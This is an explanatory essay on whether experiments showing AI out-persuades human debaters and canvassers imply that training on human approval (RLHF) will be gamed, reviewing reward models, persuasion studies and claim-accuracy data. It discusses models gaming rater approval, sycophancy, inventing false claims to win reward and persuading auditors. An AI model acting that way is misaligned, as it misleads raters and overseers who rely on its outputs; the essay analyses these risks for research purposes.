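# Do AI persuasion experiments show that training on human approval will be gamed?

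## The inference, the objection and what would make the evidence valid

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, get much of their conversational manner from human judgements of their answers. Developers train a model to be more likely to give answers people approve of, where "approval" means a favourable rating, a thumbs-up or a choice of one answer over another. The standard form of this approval-based training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

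A separate line of research measures how well the same models change people's minds. A participant discusses, say, a government policy with a chatbot, and researchers check whether the participant's opinion has changed. The models have become good enough at this to beat champion debaters in the experiments that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. Some people infer from such results that a system that can persuade people will learn to win approval it does not deserve once its training rewards approval. That would be gaming approval, which means raising approval without a matching rise in the quality that approval should track.

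The objection is that these experiments measure changes in belief, whereas the training rewards approval, and a chatbot can get either without the other. Whether the objection succeeds depends on details of how the training and the experiments work.

### How approval-based training works

A language model is first trained to predict text. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to the later stages of training, explains that a model given a quiz question at this point may well continue with another, because quiz questions usually follow one another in its training text. Developers call everything after this first stage post-training. It usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and training on human approval comes after that.

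The rater, a paid annotator or an ordinary user, sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the common formats: a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, an eight-point scale that rules out ties, and plain thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Even when raters use a finer scale, developers have often reduced the answer to A or B. The choice is also only relative, so a rater may pick one of two wrong responses, and the record doesn't show whether either is true.

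Human judgement is slow and expensive (Lambert's example of a *smaller* data contract runs to about $500,000), so the developer trains a second network, the reward model, to predict what a rater would choose. In the usual set-up the reward model gives each response a number, *r*, and training adjusts those numbers until this formula fits the choices that raters made:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

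If the two scores are equal, A is chosen half the time. If A's score is 1 higher, A is chosen about 73% of the time, and if it is 2 higher, about 88%.

In the main training that follows, the language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring responses become more probable. This repeats many times with no person reading the results. A related method that takes less compute, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the raters' comparisons. In both methods, the training signal contains no information about why a rater preferred a response, so it doesn't distinguish a response that won because it was right from one that won because it looked thorough.

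*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that people tend to run together under the word "reward". R\* is what the developer really wants, such as a correct answer. R^human is the rating that a person gives in practice, usually in a hurry. R^train is the score used in training, typically the reward model's. A language model can raise R^train by exploiting a quirk of the reward model that would fool no human, but people can then see that the output is bad and discard it. Gaming approval, which means raising R^human without raising R\*, is worse. It is also harder, because a trick that works on the reward model has to work on people too. There is reason to expect some tricks to work on both, because the reward model was trained on human judgments.

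Raters have known biases. According to Lambert, they put too much weight on how a response begins and tend to favour length and certain kinds of formatting. They also reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of accuracy.

Developers have not made public how much of today's training still depends on human approval. Lambert writes that the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown, and *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes most providers as heavily dependent on RLHF and not very open about it. The change since 2022 is clearer. That year, a reward model trained on human comparisons drove the reinforcement learning. By 2025, according to Lambert and Timbers's *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (2026), large-scale training on checkable rewards had become central, at least in the recipes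 developers publish. With a checkable reward, a program checks whether the sum is right or the code passes its tests.

Training recipes vary even within one company, the chipmaker NVIDIA. Its report on *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes one stage of checkable-reward training that covers every environment, including chat and safety. A few months later, for *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), the company ran checkable rewards and RLHF side by side, sending each sample to either a verifier or a reward model. Developers also use AI graders to mark open-ended answers that no simple program can check. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained small models on medical, legal and financial tasks and found that low-cost graders gave results that were, on average, within one to three points of those from the best grader they tried.

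All this narrows the inference but does not refute it. Charm does not help code pass its tests. It might help with an AI grader, since, as *What Broke & Why* puts it, "models can be flattered, padded, and fooled". And programs still cannot check answers that involve advice, tone, feedback on someone's work or most open questions.

### How a persuasion experiment works

A persuasion experiment is a randomized study with a measurement before and after. In the one by Hackenburg and colleagues, each participant first rated their agreement with one of ten British policy stances on three 0-to-100 items, which the researchers averaged. Software then randomly assigned the participant to a text chat with an AI persuader, a human persuader or, as a control, an AI that talked about a neutral, non-political subject. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a person or a machine.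 Chats ran from two to ten turns, and participants could leave after the second. The persuasive chats had a median length of six turns and 14 minutes. Participants then rated the same three items again.

The control group shows how much people's answers change when nobody tries to persuade them. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that average agreement rises from 40 to 53 among people who talked to the AI persuader, and from 40 to 42 in the control group. The attitude change in the first group is 13 points, but the persuasiveness of the AI is 11, because we subtract the control group's 2. Hackenburg and colleagues made this comparison with a regression that also adjusts for each person's starting attitude, the issue, how many such chats the person had already had, and differences among individual persuaders and participants.

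Afterwards, participants also rated their partner on how strong the arguments were, how much they had learned, whether they felt understood and whether they enjoyed the conversation. These ratings are the closest thing to approval in the procedure, but no model learned from them because the researchers did no training. They instructed existing models to persuade by supplying information.

The persuader also argues for an *assigned* position. Most policy questions have no known correct answer, so a shift of 11 points could come from good reasons or from manipulation. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) points out that people and AI systems told to change someone's opinion will probably mix rational and manipulative tactics. The line between the two is not always clear, since a selective choice of true facts could count as either.

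### The inference, and who has argued for it

Laid out in steps, the inference runs:

1. Language models are becoming more persuasive.
2. Winning a rater's approval draws on the same skill as changing a person's mind.
3. Approval-based training strengthens whatever wins approval, whether or not the response deserves it.
4. So models that developers train on approval will increasingly game it.

This inference is a reconstruction. Several authors have argued for parts of it, but none of the works below contains all of it, and some support it less than they first seem to.

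In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training AI systems by having two of them argue in front of a human judge, with the win going to whichever convinced the judge. They addressed the obvious worry in a section headed "Training superhuman AI to be convincing sounds dangerous!" Their remedy was to have the opponent expose lies. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, the honest debater wins, so training a system to be convincing also trains it to be truthful. Ordinary approval-based training, such as RLHF, has no such opponent. The rater compares two responses, but neither points out the flaws in the other. Anyone who shared the worry about debate therefore has more reason to worry about RLHF.

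Writing in 2021 about the risks of AI persuasion, Beth Barnes argued that it is cheap to ask raters whether an explanation persuaded them, but expensive to find experts who can say whether it was right. She also expected that training on naive customer feedback would produce systems that tell people what they want to hear and reinforce what they already believe. She was predicting gaming rather than persuasion in the experimenters' sense, which requires a change of opinion.

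Ajeya Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) contains the same split. Cotra imagines a company that trains a very capable model on human feedback until it understands its raters' psychology well. She argues that such a model would "play the training game": it would make its behaviour look as good as possible, and disregard what its trainers intended wherever that raised its reward. She compares this to a barista who turns up the charm for tips and to shady rhetoric in advertising. This comes close to stating the second premise explicitly. But in another of her examples, the model is rewarded for leaving the raters' beliefs unchanged. When they are wrong about something, it gets more reward by repeating their mistake than by correcting it, as would a model trained by the Catholic Church of the 1400s that had found out the Earth goes round the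 Sun.

Wen and colleagues come closest to the conclusion. They hypothesize that RLHF could make models better at convincing people that they are right when they are wrong. But their argument starts from the errors of hurried raters, which the reward model inherits and the training then exploits. They do not use the growing persuasiveness of models as a premise and, if anything, treat convincingness as a result of the training.

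Finally, in the introduction to the 2026 persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues write that AI systems with misaligned objectives could use persuasion to sway consequential decisions, including the judgements of the people who audit them, and they cite Irving and colleagues among others. This single sentence connects persuasion research to the oversight of AI, but it concerns auditors rather than training, and none of the four experiments contains an auditor.

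Persuasion experiments test the first premise directly. The third is close to a description of the training method, though training can strengthen a behaviour only if it first appears in the model's own responses. The argument also assumes that raters make mistakes, since no amount of skill would get a wrong answer past a rater who always knew the right one. The inference therefore depends mostly on the second premise, the claim of a shared skill, which measuring how far opinions move does not test.

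### The objection

A chatbot can win approval without persuading anyone. For example, someone who already thinks well of a business plan may click the thumbs-up when a chatbot calls it excellent, though their rating of the plan on a scale from 0 to 100 hasn't changed. A response that wins because it is longer or more neatly laid out can likewise leave every opinion unchanged. People who build these systems know about the problem. Lambert mentions a question, inspired by the AI researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, given the risk of sycophancy. If gaming mostly takes this form, a model could be very poor at persuasion and still game approval routinely, so low persuasion scores would be falsely reassuring.

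Persuasion can also fail to earn approval. In an experiment, researchers tell the model to argue for a position that the participant may reject. A rater comparing two responses usually hasn't asked for such an argument. Pressing a point may well change the rater's mind but also annoy them, and the rating will reflect the annoyance. To the extent that this is common, approval-based training will discourage persuasion, and persuasion scores will overstate the risk of gaming.

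One half of the objection implies that the experiments understate the problem, and the other that they overstate it. Overall, the objection implies only that persuasion scores are a poor guide to how much gaming to expect. That is no reassurance about gaming itself, though people sometimes treat the objection as good news.

A defender of the inference could reasonably reply that winning approval and changing minds are at least somewhat related, because both require some grasp of what a person thinks and which words will work on them. That seems right, but sharing a skill is weak evidence that performance at one task predicts performance at the other. Good waiters and good barristers both read people well, for example, but nobody would use a barrister's verdicts to forecast a waiter's tips.

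All four combinations of approval and belief change are ordinary events:

| | Belief changed | Belief unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval won** | A homeowner means to replace an old boiler, reads the chatbot's case for repairing it, changes their mind and clicks thumbs-up. | An amateur poet who is proud of a poem hears that it is wonderful and clicks thumbs-up. |
| **Approval not won** | A tenant learns that the lease does not allow them to leave early, accepts that this is so, and clicks thumbs-down in irritation. | A cook asks for a soup recipe, gets a lecture about salt, ignores it and clicks thumbs-down. |

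A persuasion experiment measures whether a conversation changed someone's belief, while approval-based training responds to whether the person approved of the conversation, and neither measure establishes whether what the AI said was true. Someone persuaded that their boiler is beyond repair may have been told the truth, as may someone who hears that their poem is wonderful. Approval can be gamed with or without a change in belief, and detecting it requires someone who knows more than the rater did.

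### Belief about a topic and belief about an answer

Much of the dispute depends on an ambiguity in the phrase "changing a belief". It can mean changing what a person thinks about a topic, such as whether the government should raise a tax, or convincing them that *this particular answer is correct*.

The human study by Wen and colleagues is about the latter. In its question-answering part, each rater received a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for the answer it had chosen. The rater had three minutes to decide which answer was right and rated their confidence in the model's answer as 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%. Anything above 50% counted as approval. The raters need not have had any opinion about the passage beforehand, and approving of the response meant believing it.

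On that definition, a rater cannot approve without believing, and half of the objection disappears. Defenders of the inference usually mean this when they say that models will "persuade" raters. Sceptics who say that flattery persuades nobody are thinking of opinions about topics, so both sides can be right.

In practice, a rater's belief about a response can change when their belief about the topic doesn't. Irving and colleagues worried about belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether one already agrees with its conclusion. If a rater is sure of something false and a response repeats it, the rater forms a new, mistaken belief that the response is correct, without changing their view of the topic. A persuasion experiment would record no effect, even though the reward model would record a success. Sometimes neither kind of belief is involved, as when a writer half knows that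 the praise is empty and enjoys it anyway.

Which sense matters depends on the task. When raters check a proof or a program, approval is mostly a belief that the answer is correct. When they ask for advice or for comments on their own work, liking plays a larger part. Standard persuasion experiments fit neither case well, because they measure opinions on contested policies, where there is usually no correct answer.

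### What would count as evidence

Evidence supports a hypothesis to the extent that it is more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The ratio of those two probabilities is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' rule says what to do with it:

odds after = odds before × P(evidence if approval will be gamed) / P(evidence if it will not)

In an example with invented numbers, someone starts out at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, on the claim that approval-based training will lead to gaming. They think rising persuasiveness had a probability of 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.8 if it is false. The ratio is 1.125, so the evidence raises their probability only slightly, from 50% to about 53%.

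The second number is as high as 0.8 because models have been getting better at nearly everything. They know more, write better and answer at length in under a second, and Hackenburg and colleagues attribute most of AI's advantage to the amount of information it can deliver. A model whose raters never made a mistake would have those strengths too. Defending the inference would require arguing that persuasiveness would probably have stalled if approval had not been gamed, and it is hard to see why it would have.

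More persuasion studies don't help much either, because they mostly confirm the same fact, that models persuade well. Applying the ratio of 1.125 once for each of ten studies would raise the 50% to 76%, but this wrongly treats the studies as independent. Someone who already accepts that models persuade well should barely change their estimate after the tenth study.

In another invented example, a developer trains a model on user ratings, checks its answers against a key, and finds that ratings have risen but correctness has not. If that result has a probability of 0.6 when the claim is true and 0.1 when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 6, and a 50% probability that the claim is true rises to 86%. This study is more informative because the training optimized approval, the developer measured approval itself, and somebody knew the right answers. A typical persuasion experiment instructs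 the model instead of training it, measures opinions instead of approval, and uses policy questions that have no key. Its score is a proxy for the outcome of interest, roughly as a cholesterol reading is for a heart attack, and is useful only so far as changes in the score predict changes in that outcome.

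## AI against debaters and canvassers, and persuasion in daily use

The best evidence for the first premise, that models persuade well, comes from four experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran between October 2025 and May 2026. The experiments cover 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In each conversation, a human or an AI tried to persuade the participant or, in the control group, chatted about something neutral. Three of the experiments measured opinions on British policies, and the fourth measured charitable donations. The paper came out in June 2026, and the November revision includes a follow-up survey. Participants' ratings of their conversation partners are the paper's most useful data on approval, but they are hard to interpret without knowing why the AI was more persuasive.

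### AI's lead over human persuaders

To give the humans a good chance, the researchers recruited skilled persuaders as well as ordinary survey workers. The skilled group included the top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. It also included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policy stances they expected to argue best and did about eight hours of paid research. The other skilled persuaders were 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations. Everyone except the ordinary survey workers competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

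Commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI were on the other side, instructed to argue by supplying information. The figures below are points on the 0-to-100 agreement scale, minus the change in the control group.

| Human persuaders | Their persuasiveness | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top tournament performers | 7.2 | 5.6 |
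| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The AI's own score was about 13, so the debaters managed a little under two-thirds of it before coaching. (The bottom row compares the coached debaters only with the AI in the same experiment. On that basis the lead over the debaters before coaching was 6.0, so the fair comparison is 6.0 with 4.1.)

Hackenburg and colleagues found no sign that the averages hid a few exceptional human persuaders. They estimated a separate effect for each human in the first two experiments, and the best, a coached debater, came out 4 points below the AI. The AI also led on all ten policy issues. In most of the human conversations, the persuaders reported relying more on stories, values or open questions than on facts, which are the AI's strength. The AI's lead over those conversations was 6.0 points, so it did not win only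 because its opponents relied on facts.

So the first premise is well supported. But the experiments don't show whether approval-based training made the models persuasive, because developers had already given them some kind of post-training and the researchers had no versions without it for comparison.

### Length, speed and the number of claims

Coaching did little to make the debaters more persuasive. They got a tool that let them chat with the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the other person, and look up what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions, they wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) runs from −0.5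 to 2.5, so the rise could easily be chance.

Limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies had a much larger effect. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply and took less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and 95 seconds. In one condition, the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' message length and made it wait about 92 seconds before each reply. Its lead over the coached champion debaters dropped from 4.1 points to 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6. Under these limits, the AI was still roughly twice as persuasive as an ordinary survey worker.

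Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasiveness depends on the number of checkable claims a persuader makes. They had software extract the claims from each persuader's messages and check them by web search. The restriction cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Across 13 experimental conditions, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims.

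On the logarithmic scale, each doubling of the number of claims has the same effect. Going from 12 claims to 37 is about 1.6 doublings, and the AI lost 4.2 points under the restriction. If the number of claims explains the whole loss, each doubling adds about 2.6 points.

That is probably too simple. The 89% describes 13 averages, not individual conversations, and many other things increase along with the number of claims. The debaters' results don't fit it very well either. Their 54% increase was about 1.6 extra claims, which implies they made only four or five per conversation after coaching, yet they tied with an AI that made about 12.

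The AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans did, though it also hedged less. Adjusting for these habits did not reduce its lead, which suggests that it did not win by sounding sure of itself.

The second premise is that approval and persuasion draw on the same skill. Given these results, that skill might be little more than writing a lot very quickly. Raters tend to favour long answers, as Lambert's textbook notes, and long answers full of facts also change minds. A developer can measure length and correct for it, but correcting for false claims is harder because somebody has to check them.

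### Donations, and what remained months later

In the fourth experiment, participants talked either to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023. Each participant could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence. The AI persuaded more people to give something, and those who gave also gave more.

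A donation is a little closer to a thumbs-up than an opinion is, because both are actions. However, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) points out that effects on attitudes and on behaviour do not always correspond. Donating also differs from clicking a thumbs-up because it costs money.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the participants back. In the opinion experiments, 2,782 people answered the same questions again, a median of ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 about four and a half months after their chat, and the researchers no longer detected an effect on what they gave. In an earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion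 with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36 and 42% of the effect remained after one month.

This decay is somewhat reassuring about elections, but it has almost no bearing on approval-based training. Raters judge a response within minutes of reading it, and the reward model learns from that judgment even if the rater later changes their mind. Decay would matter only if developers asked raters again months later and trained on the second answer.

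### What participants said about their partners

After each conversation in the opinion experiments, participants also rated their partner on seven scales from 0 to 100. Restricting the AI to human length and speed changed these ratings as well as its persuasiveness:

| Outcome | Change when the AI was restricted |
|---|---|
| Persuasiveness | −4.2 |
| Strength of the partner's arguments | about −11.8 |
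| How much the participant learned | about −11.8 |
| Feeling understood | −6.8 |
| Enjoyment | −6.4 |
| How human the partner seemed | +7.5 |

This is the paper's best evidence for the second premise. The researchers assigned the restriction at random, which shows that it caused the fall in both persuasiveness and the ratings. At least one feature of a chatbot's style therefore raises both. Training a model on those ratings for argument strength, learning or enjoyment would have pushed it towards long, fast replies full of facts, and would probably have made it more persuasive too, even if nobody had asked for that.

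The donation experiment is further evidence of this. Participants rated the AI above the canvassers on the strength of its arguments, how much they learned, empathy and enjoyment.

The AI may have deserved its higher ratings. A conversation with three times as many facts may well teach people more, in which case a higher rating for learning is correct. The worry is that participants were bad at telling good facts from bad ones.

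Participants had also rated whether their partner "lied or made things up". Hackenburg and colleagues compared this rating with the share of the partner's claims that their software had found inaccurate. The correlation was 0.05, which means that accuracy accounted for about a quarter of one per cent of the variation in the ratings. Inaccurate claims were as strongly associated as accurate ones with participants' sense of having learned a lot, and about as strongly associated with changes of opinion.

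If that pattern held in training, an invented statistic would earn as much reward as a real one. It would also be easier to produce, because a model that has run out of true facts supporting its answer can always invent more evidence.

The correlation of 0.05 should be interpreted cautiously. Nobody had asked the participants to check anything, and a single impression of a 14-minute chat is a blunt measure of whether they noticed particular errors. The software's verdicts will contain mistakes, which would also pull the correlation towards zero. Similar accuracy among the persuaders can't explain the low correlation, because some models were more accurate than the humans on average and others were far less accurate. Even with generous allowances for the other problems, 0.05 is hard to reconcile with an audience that reliably catches falsehoods.

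One weakness in the evidence linking persuasiveness to ratings is that the restriction changed both the length and the speed of the AI's replies. Perhaps opinions moved less because the AI gave fewer facts, while enjoyment fell because people were bored by waiting a minute and a half for each reply. Persuasion and enjoyment would then have fallen together without depending on the same skill. Testing an AI that sent short messages instantly would help separate these explanations.

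Participants also gave their ratings after the persuasion had or hadn't worked. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the AI's higher ratings in the donation experiment may partly reflect "a general sense of having been convinced". The results offer slight evidence of this. The researchers had told the AI to use one fundraising technique, explaining concretely what a donation achieves, but participants rated the AI above the canvassers on all seven techniques in the questionnaire. The biggest gap, 15.0 points, was for getting people to plan how they would act on their intention, which was not part of the AI's instructions. The AI may have strayed from its instructions, but a general sense of having been convinced seems at least as likely an explanation.

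If being convinced makes people think better of everything about their partner, then the ratings are partly a second measurement of persuasion and aren't independent evidence. This gives the sceptic little support, though, because persuasion would then lead directly to approval. The effect would be limited to conversations in which there was an opinion to change, which excludes much of what people use chatbots for.

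The biggest gap is that nobody had to judge an answer that the researchers knew to be right or wrong. The software checked individual claims, which is more than most persuasion experiments offer, but accurate figures don't guarantee a good argument, and a strong argument can include a wrong figure. In Wen and colleagues' terms, the experiments measured something like R^human, the person's rating, but only a small part of R\*, the real quality, so they can't show whether ratings rose without a rise in quality.

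The restriction experiment also compares two chatbots that were both trying to persuade, so it doesn't test the previous section's objection that people dislike unwanted argument. A test of that would compare the ratings of a chatbot that argues with those of one that simply helps.

### Persuasion in ordinary use

Everyone in these experiments had agreed to a conversation for pay. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion during ordinary chatbot use. He randomly assigned 3,160 participants to three groups. The first spent eight weeks with a custom-built chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks. The third used the unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

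Eight weeks of quiet argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much attitudes vary between people). The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

The comparison took place within one experiment, so differences between groups of people or policies can't explain the result. But the result combines more than one effect. The quiet chatbot had to wait for users to raise economic policy, which they may not do very often while asking for help with a spreadsheet, and then had to argue without being obvious about it. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the persuasive risk to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an open attempt at persuasion.

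The result is about opinions and doesn't show whether people liked the quietly argumentative chatbot more or less than the ordinary one. If they liked it less, training on user ratings would tend to discourage the behaviour. If they didn't notice the arguing, the ratings would give the developer no reason to remove it. The effect on opinions, 0.034 standard deviations, is compatible with either possibility.

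Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, uses public events to reach a conclusion much like Kalla's. He calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because the participants volunteer their attention and probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly. His main evidence comes from the 2026 US midterm elections. One campaign used AI chatbots to canvass voters by text message. It reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied and that 10 to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more, which is about two or three long conversations per 1,000 voters targeted.

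That seems to be the strongest part of his case. He also points out that Republicans accounted for about 90% of the spending on AI-generated advertisements and then did worse than the polls had predicted. This is much weaker evidence, because an advertisement is not a conversation and polls can miss for many reasons. His examples of foreign influence operations that won no audience are limited too, because people are more likely to hear about the clumsy ones. Still, if AI persuasion were transforming politics, there would probably be clearer signs by now.

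Felix Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, makes a similar argument in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (2026). He writes that persuading people is the "easy" part and getting their attention is the hard part. Language models make persuasion cheaper, but not drastically. Simon cites an estimate that persuading one voter with a language model costs $48 to $75, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

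Simon also distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. The distinction is reasonable but hard to apply to the conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues recorded. Participants could have inspected the claims, but they mostly couldn't tell which ones were false, and false claims persuaded them about as much as true ones.

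Some writers, such as Linch (2026) in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, use "persuasion" for much more than argument. Linch includes building relationships, capturing attention and shifting people's emotions, provided the aim is to get them to do what the persuader wants. In this sense, charming a rater into giving a high score is persuasion, and the second premise becomes true almost by definition. But a test of arguments about British policy then measures only a small part of the skill. Linch thinks current systems beat professionals in the laboratory but probably not outside it, and that it is surprisingly difficult to know how persuasive they are.

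### Whether a paid rater is more like a participant or a user

Tadepalli and Simon both emphasize attention as the bottleneck. This is a good reason to doubt that chatbots will swing elections, but it doesn't protect paid raters, whose job is to read each response even when it is tiresome. In this respect, raters are much closer to survey participants than to people using a chatbot at home. Once the reward model replaces the rater, attention is no longer scarce at all, because the model processes every response in full.

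If persuasion experiments make people easier to persuade than they are in daily life, then so does paid rating. The small effect in Kalla's field experiment is therefore not much reassurance about training on paid raters.

Survey participants differ from raters in other ways too. Participants are having a conversation, while raters know that their task is to evaluate, which may make raters more critical. Raters may also have something to check an answer against. In the study by Wen and colleagues, they had the passage the question was about, though only three minutes to use it. A participant hearing about tax policy from an anonymous partner had no such source in front of them.

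Raters also usually compare two responses. If a model has already learned to write long answers full of facts, both responses will be like that, and raters will have to choose between them on other grounds. The advantage that let the AI beat debaters would then largely cancel out. It would matter most earlier in training, when only some responses have that style.

Knowing more about a subject probably helps people resist AI persuasion, but the experiments suggest it doesn't help much. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among participants at the 25th percentile of knowledge about an issue and 5.4 points among those at the 75th. This is only a rough guide to how a specialist rater would respond, because it compares AI with humans and few of the participants were experts.

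Raters know that a machine wrote what they are reading, which might make them *easier* to convince than Hackenburg and colleagues' participants, who were not told who their partner was. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening exercise is better. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person. Those who believed their partner was an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Tomaino attributes this to a belief that an AI's position is fixed, so arguing with it is pointless.

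It isn't clear how far this applies to rating, because someone scoring a finished answer has nobody to argue with, whether a person or an AI wrote it. But a large part of judging an answer well is silently looking for objections, and if people also do less of that with a machine, raters will miss more mistakes. This remains a guess, since Tomaino's studies measured what people said in live exchanges.

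Developers also collect ratings from ordinary users, and the field experiment seems more relevant to those ratings because users choose their own subjects and can leave whenever they like. A chatbot may go weeks without a chance to persuade a user about economic policy.

To game approval, however, a chatbot needs the user to think well of an answer the user asked for, so it doesn't have to find an opening for a subject of its own. Someone who has just asked for advice is already paying attention and probably hopes the answer will be good. An amateur poet who asks a chatbot about a poem, for example, will read the whole reply, so the chatbot doesn't face the obstacle that kept Kalla's chatbot from changing many minds about economic policy.

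## Models trained to persuade

Persuasion experiments are evidence that training on human approval will be gamed only if that training also supplies whatever makes models persuasive. The contest with debaters couldn't show what made the models persuasive, because all the AI persuaders were finished commercial models.

The largest attempt to find the cause is *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. Between December 2024 and May 2025, the researchers ran three experiments with 42,357 UK adults, who took part 76,977 times in total. Most participants discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers measured persuasiveness the same way as in the later contest with debaters, but also varied the models' size, instructions and training.

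### A reward model that predicts attitude change

Instead of predicting which response a rater would choose, the researchers' reward model predicted how far a conversation would shift someone's opinion. They built and used it as follows:

1. They took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment.
2. They cut each conversation off after the first turn, after the second, and so on, and treated every partial conversation as a separate example.
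3. They trained a copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict the attitude change at the end.
4. In the later experiments, whenever a participant sent a message, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies. The reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

The last step differs from RLHF because the persuading model was never trained on the reward model's scores. The reward model could only pick the best of what the persuading model was already likely to write. Training the persuading model on those scores would probably have had a larger effect.

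The researchers also trained the reward model to predict whether the participant gave the latest message a thumbs-up, what they would write next, and how they would rate the conversation for enjoyment, learning, argument strength and feeling understood. These extra tasks were meant to stop the model from memorizing quirks of the data, and it chose replies by predicted persuasion alone. But training on the thumbs-ups and ratings, which measure approval, may have influenced its predictions of persuasion.

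The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning to train models to imitate 9,270 conversations that had moved people further than their starting attitudes, their demographics and the issue discussed would predict.

### Size, instructions and training compared

| Change | Effect on persuasiveness (points) |
|---|---|
| Ten times more computing in a model's initial training (fitted trend) | +1.6 |
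| A hundred times more (fitted trend) | +3.2 |
| Giving the model information about the participant | +0.4 |
| Telling it to argue from facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | +2.3 |
| Letting the reward model choose replies: open models | +2.3 |
| Letting the reward model choose replies: commercial models | +0.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning on persuasive conversations: open models | +0.3 (could be chance) |
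| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | +3.5 |

Using the reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open Meta model small enough to run on a laptop, from 5.9 points to 9.0. That made it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained less, possibly because their drafts were so similar that the reward model's choice among them made little difference.

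Larger models were also more persuasive, but this trend was clear only among the open models that the researchers had given identical conversational training. Among commercial models, the trend was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The newer version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than GPT-4.5 and xAI's Grok-3, which by outside estimates were trained with roughly five and twelve times as much compute, respectively.

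One set of instructions told the model to draw out the participant's views first, with the aim of "helping them feel heard, understood, and validated". This made the model 1.5 points less persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Telling it to appeal to the participant's moral values made it 0.8 points less persuasive. If raters reward validation, as the literature on sycophancy suggests, then training on their approval would teach a model at least one habit that makes it worse at changing minds.

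### More claims, and more false ones

As in the contest with debaters, software extracted and checked the models' claims, 466,769 in all. Its ratings agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample (a correlation of 0.84). It rated 81% of the claims accurate, but the changes that made models more persuasive tended to lower that share. Letting the reward model choose replies for the open models added about one claim per conversation and reduced the accurate share by 2.2 percentage points. Telling the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence reduced its accurate share from 78% to 62%.

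In the most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training, the effect reached 15.9 points. Those conversations contained 22.5 claims on average, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16% across all conditions.

The researchers found no evidence that false claims persuade better than true ones. Telling Llama 3.1 405B, the largest open model, to use made-up information didn't make it more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. A more useful comparison covers all the experimental conditions. For a given total number of claims, conditions with more inaccurate ones were never significantly more persuasive, and in two of the four sets of conversations they were significantly less so.

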